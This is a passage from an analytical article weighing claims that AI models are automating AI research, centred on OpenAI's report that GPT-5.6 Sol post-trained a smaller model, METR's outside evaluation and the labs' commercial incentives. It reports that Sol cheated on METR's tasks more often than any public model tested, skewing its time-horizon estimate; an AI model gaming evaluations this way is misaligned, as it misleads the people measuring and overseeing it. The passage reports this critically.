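In July 2026, OpenAI said that its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had post-trained a smaller model, Luna, by itself. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, a researcher used a "fairly under-specified prompt" to tell Sol to find the right training settings, choose suitable GPUs, start the training script and check that everything was running. OpenAI researcher Kathy Shi said that a team of senior researchers might previously have done this work, and that an automated researcher now felt "pretty close".

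A colleague, Jason Liu, then described a smaller achievement, explaining that most of the settings already existed because OpenAI had used them to post-train Sol itself. Sol had to adapt them for a smaller model and run the training. Liu estimated that this would otherwise have taken two staff researchers "maybe an extra two weeks", or up to four weeks of one person's time.

That saving is still valuable, but adapting a working recipe is much easier than devising one, as the agents in PostTrainBench had to. Liu's figure is also an estimate by an employee of the company that sells the model, and no second team did the same job by hand for comparison.

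The Decoder describes little documentation. OpenAI showed a partly redacted version of the prompt and the results of an internal benchmark, on which Sol scored 16.2 points higher than GPT-5.5. The benchmark uses tasks based on real AI research, such as debugging research systems and improving another model. Neither the prompt nor the benchmark score shows how many attempts the Luna run took, whether anyone stepped in, or how good Luna would have been if people had chosen the settings. A log of the run would show the first two, but finding out the third would require training a second version with settings chosen by people.

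OpenAI also reported that the average researcher's daily output of tokens had more than doubled from the peak with GPT-5.5, and that the share of its computing power used to run models for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. The company acknowledges that these figures don't directly measure research progress. An agent can produce many tokens without making progress. In a separate post, OpenAI says Sol was instrumental in making the systems that run its models more efficient. Agents also did well at this kind of measurable engineering in the long runs.

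METR (2026) offers a partial outside check, having tested Sol before the July claim. It tried to estimate Sol's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. According to R&D World, the estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and METR considered neither figure a robust measurement. METR still concluded that Sol doesn't make fully automated AI research possible, which fits Liu's description better than Shi's.

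### Commercial interests

All three companies gain from looking advanced, and a leader who says that AI is speeding up the lab's work helps them look that way. Fortune (2026) noted that when Anthropic published its June figures, it was valued at almost $1 trillion and preparing to sell shares to the public. Google released Argon while trying to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic after months of delays, according to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Launches Flagship AI Model Gemini 4 Argon* (2026).

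A company can also have reasons to play down automation. Google's finding of no significant acceleration appeared in a safety report, where such a finding is reassuring. Claims of fast progress can also serve more than one purpose. Favaro and Clark use theirs to argue that the world should have the option of a coordinated pause. The Huxiu commentary accuses AI executives of promising investors miracles while warning politicians of disaster, to keep competitors out. That is speculation about motives, and it gives no reason to think that any particular figure is false.

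Admissions that weaken a company's own case are easier to believe. Anthropic didn't need to publish the 20% result beside the 64%, and Liu's correction made OpenAI's launch claim less impressive. Fully independent outside evaluators would be a better safeguard, but METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post about Sol because OpenAI had shared sensitive information for the evaluation.
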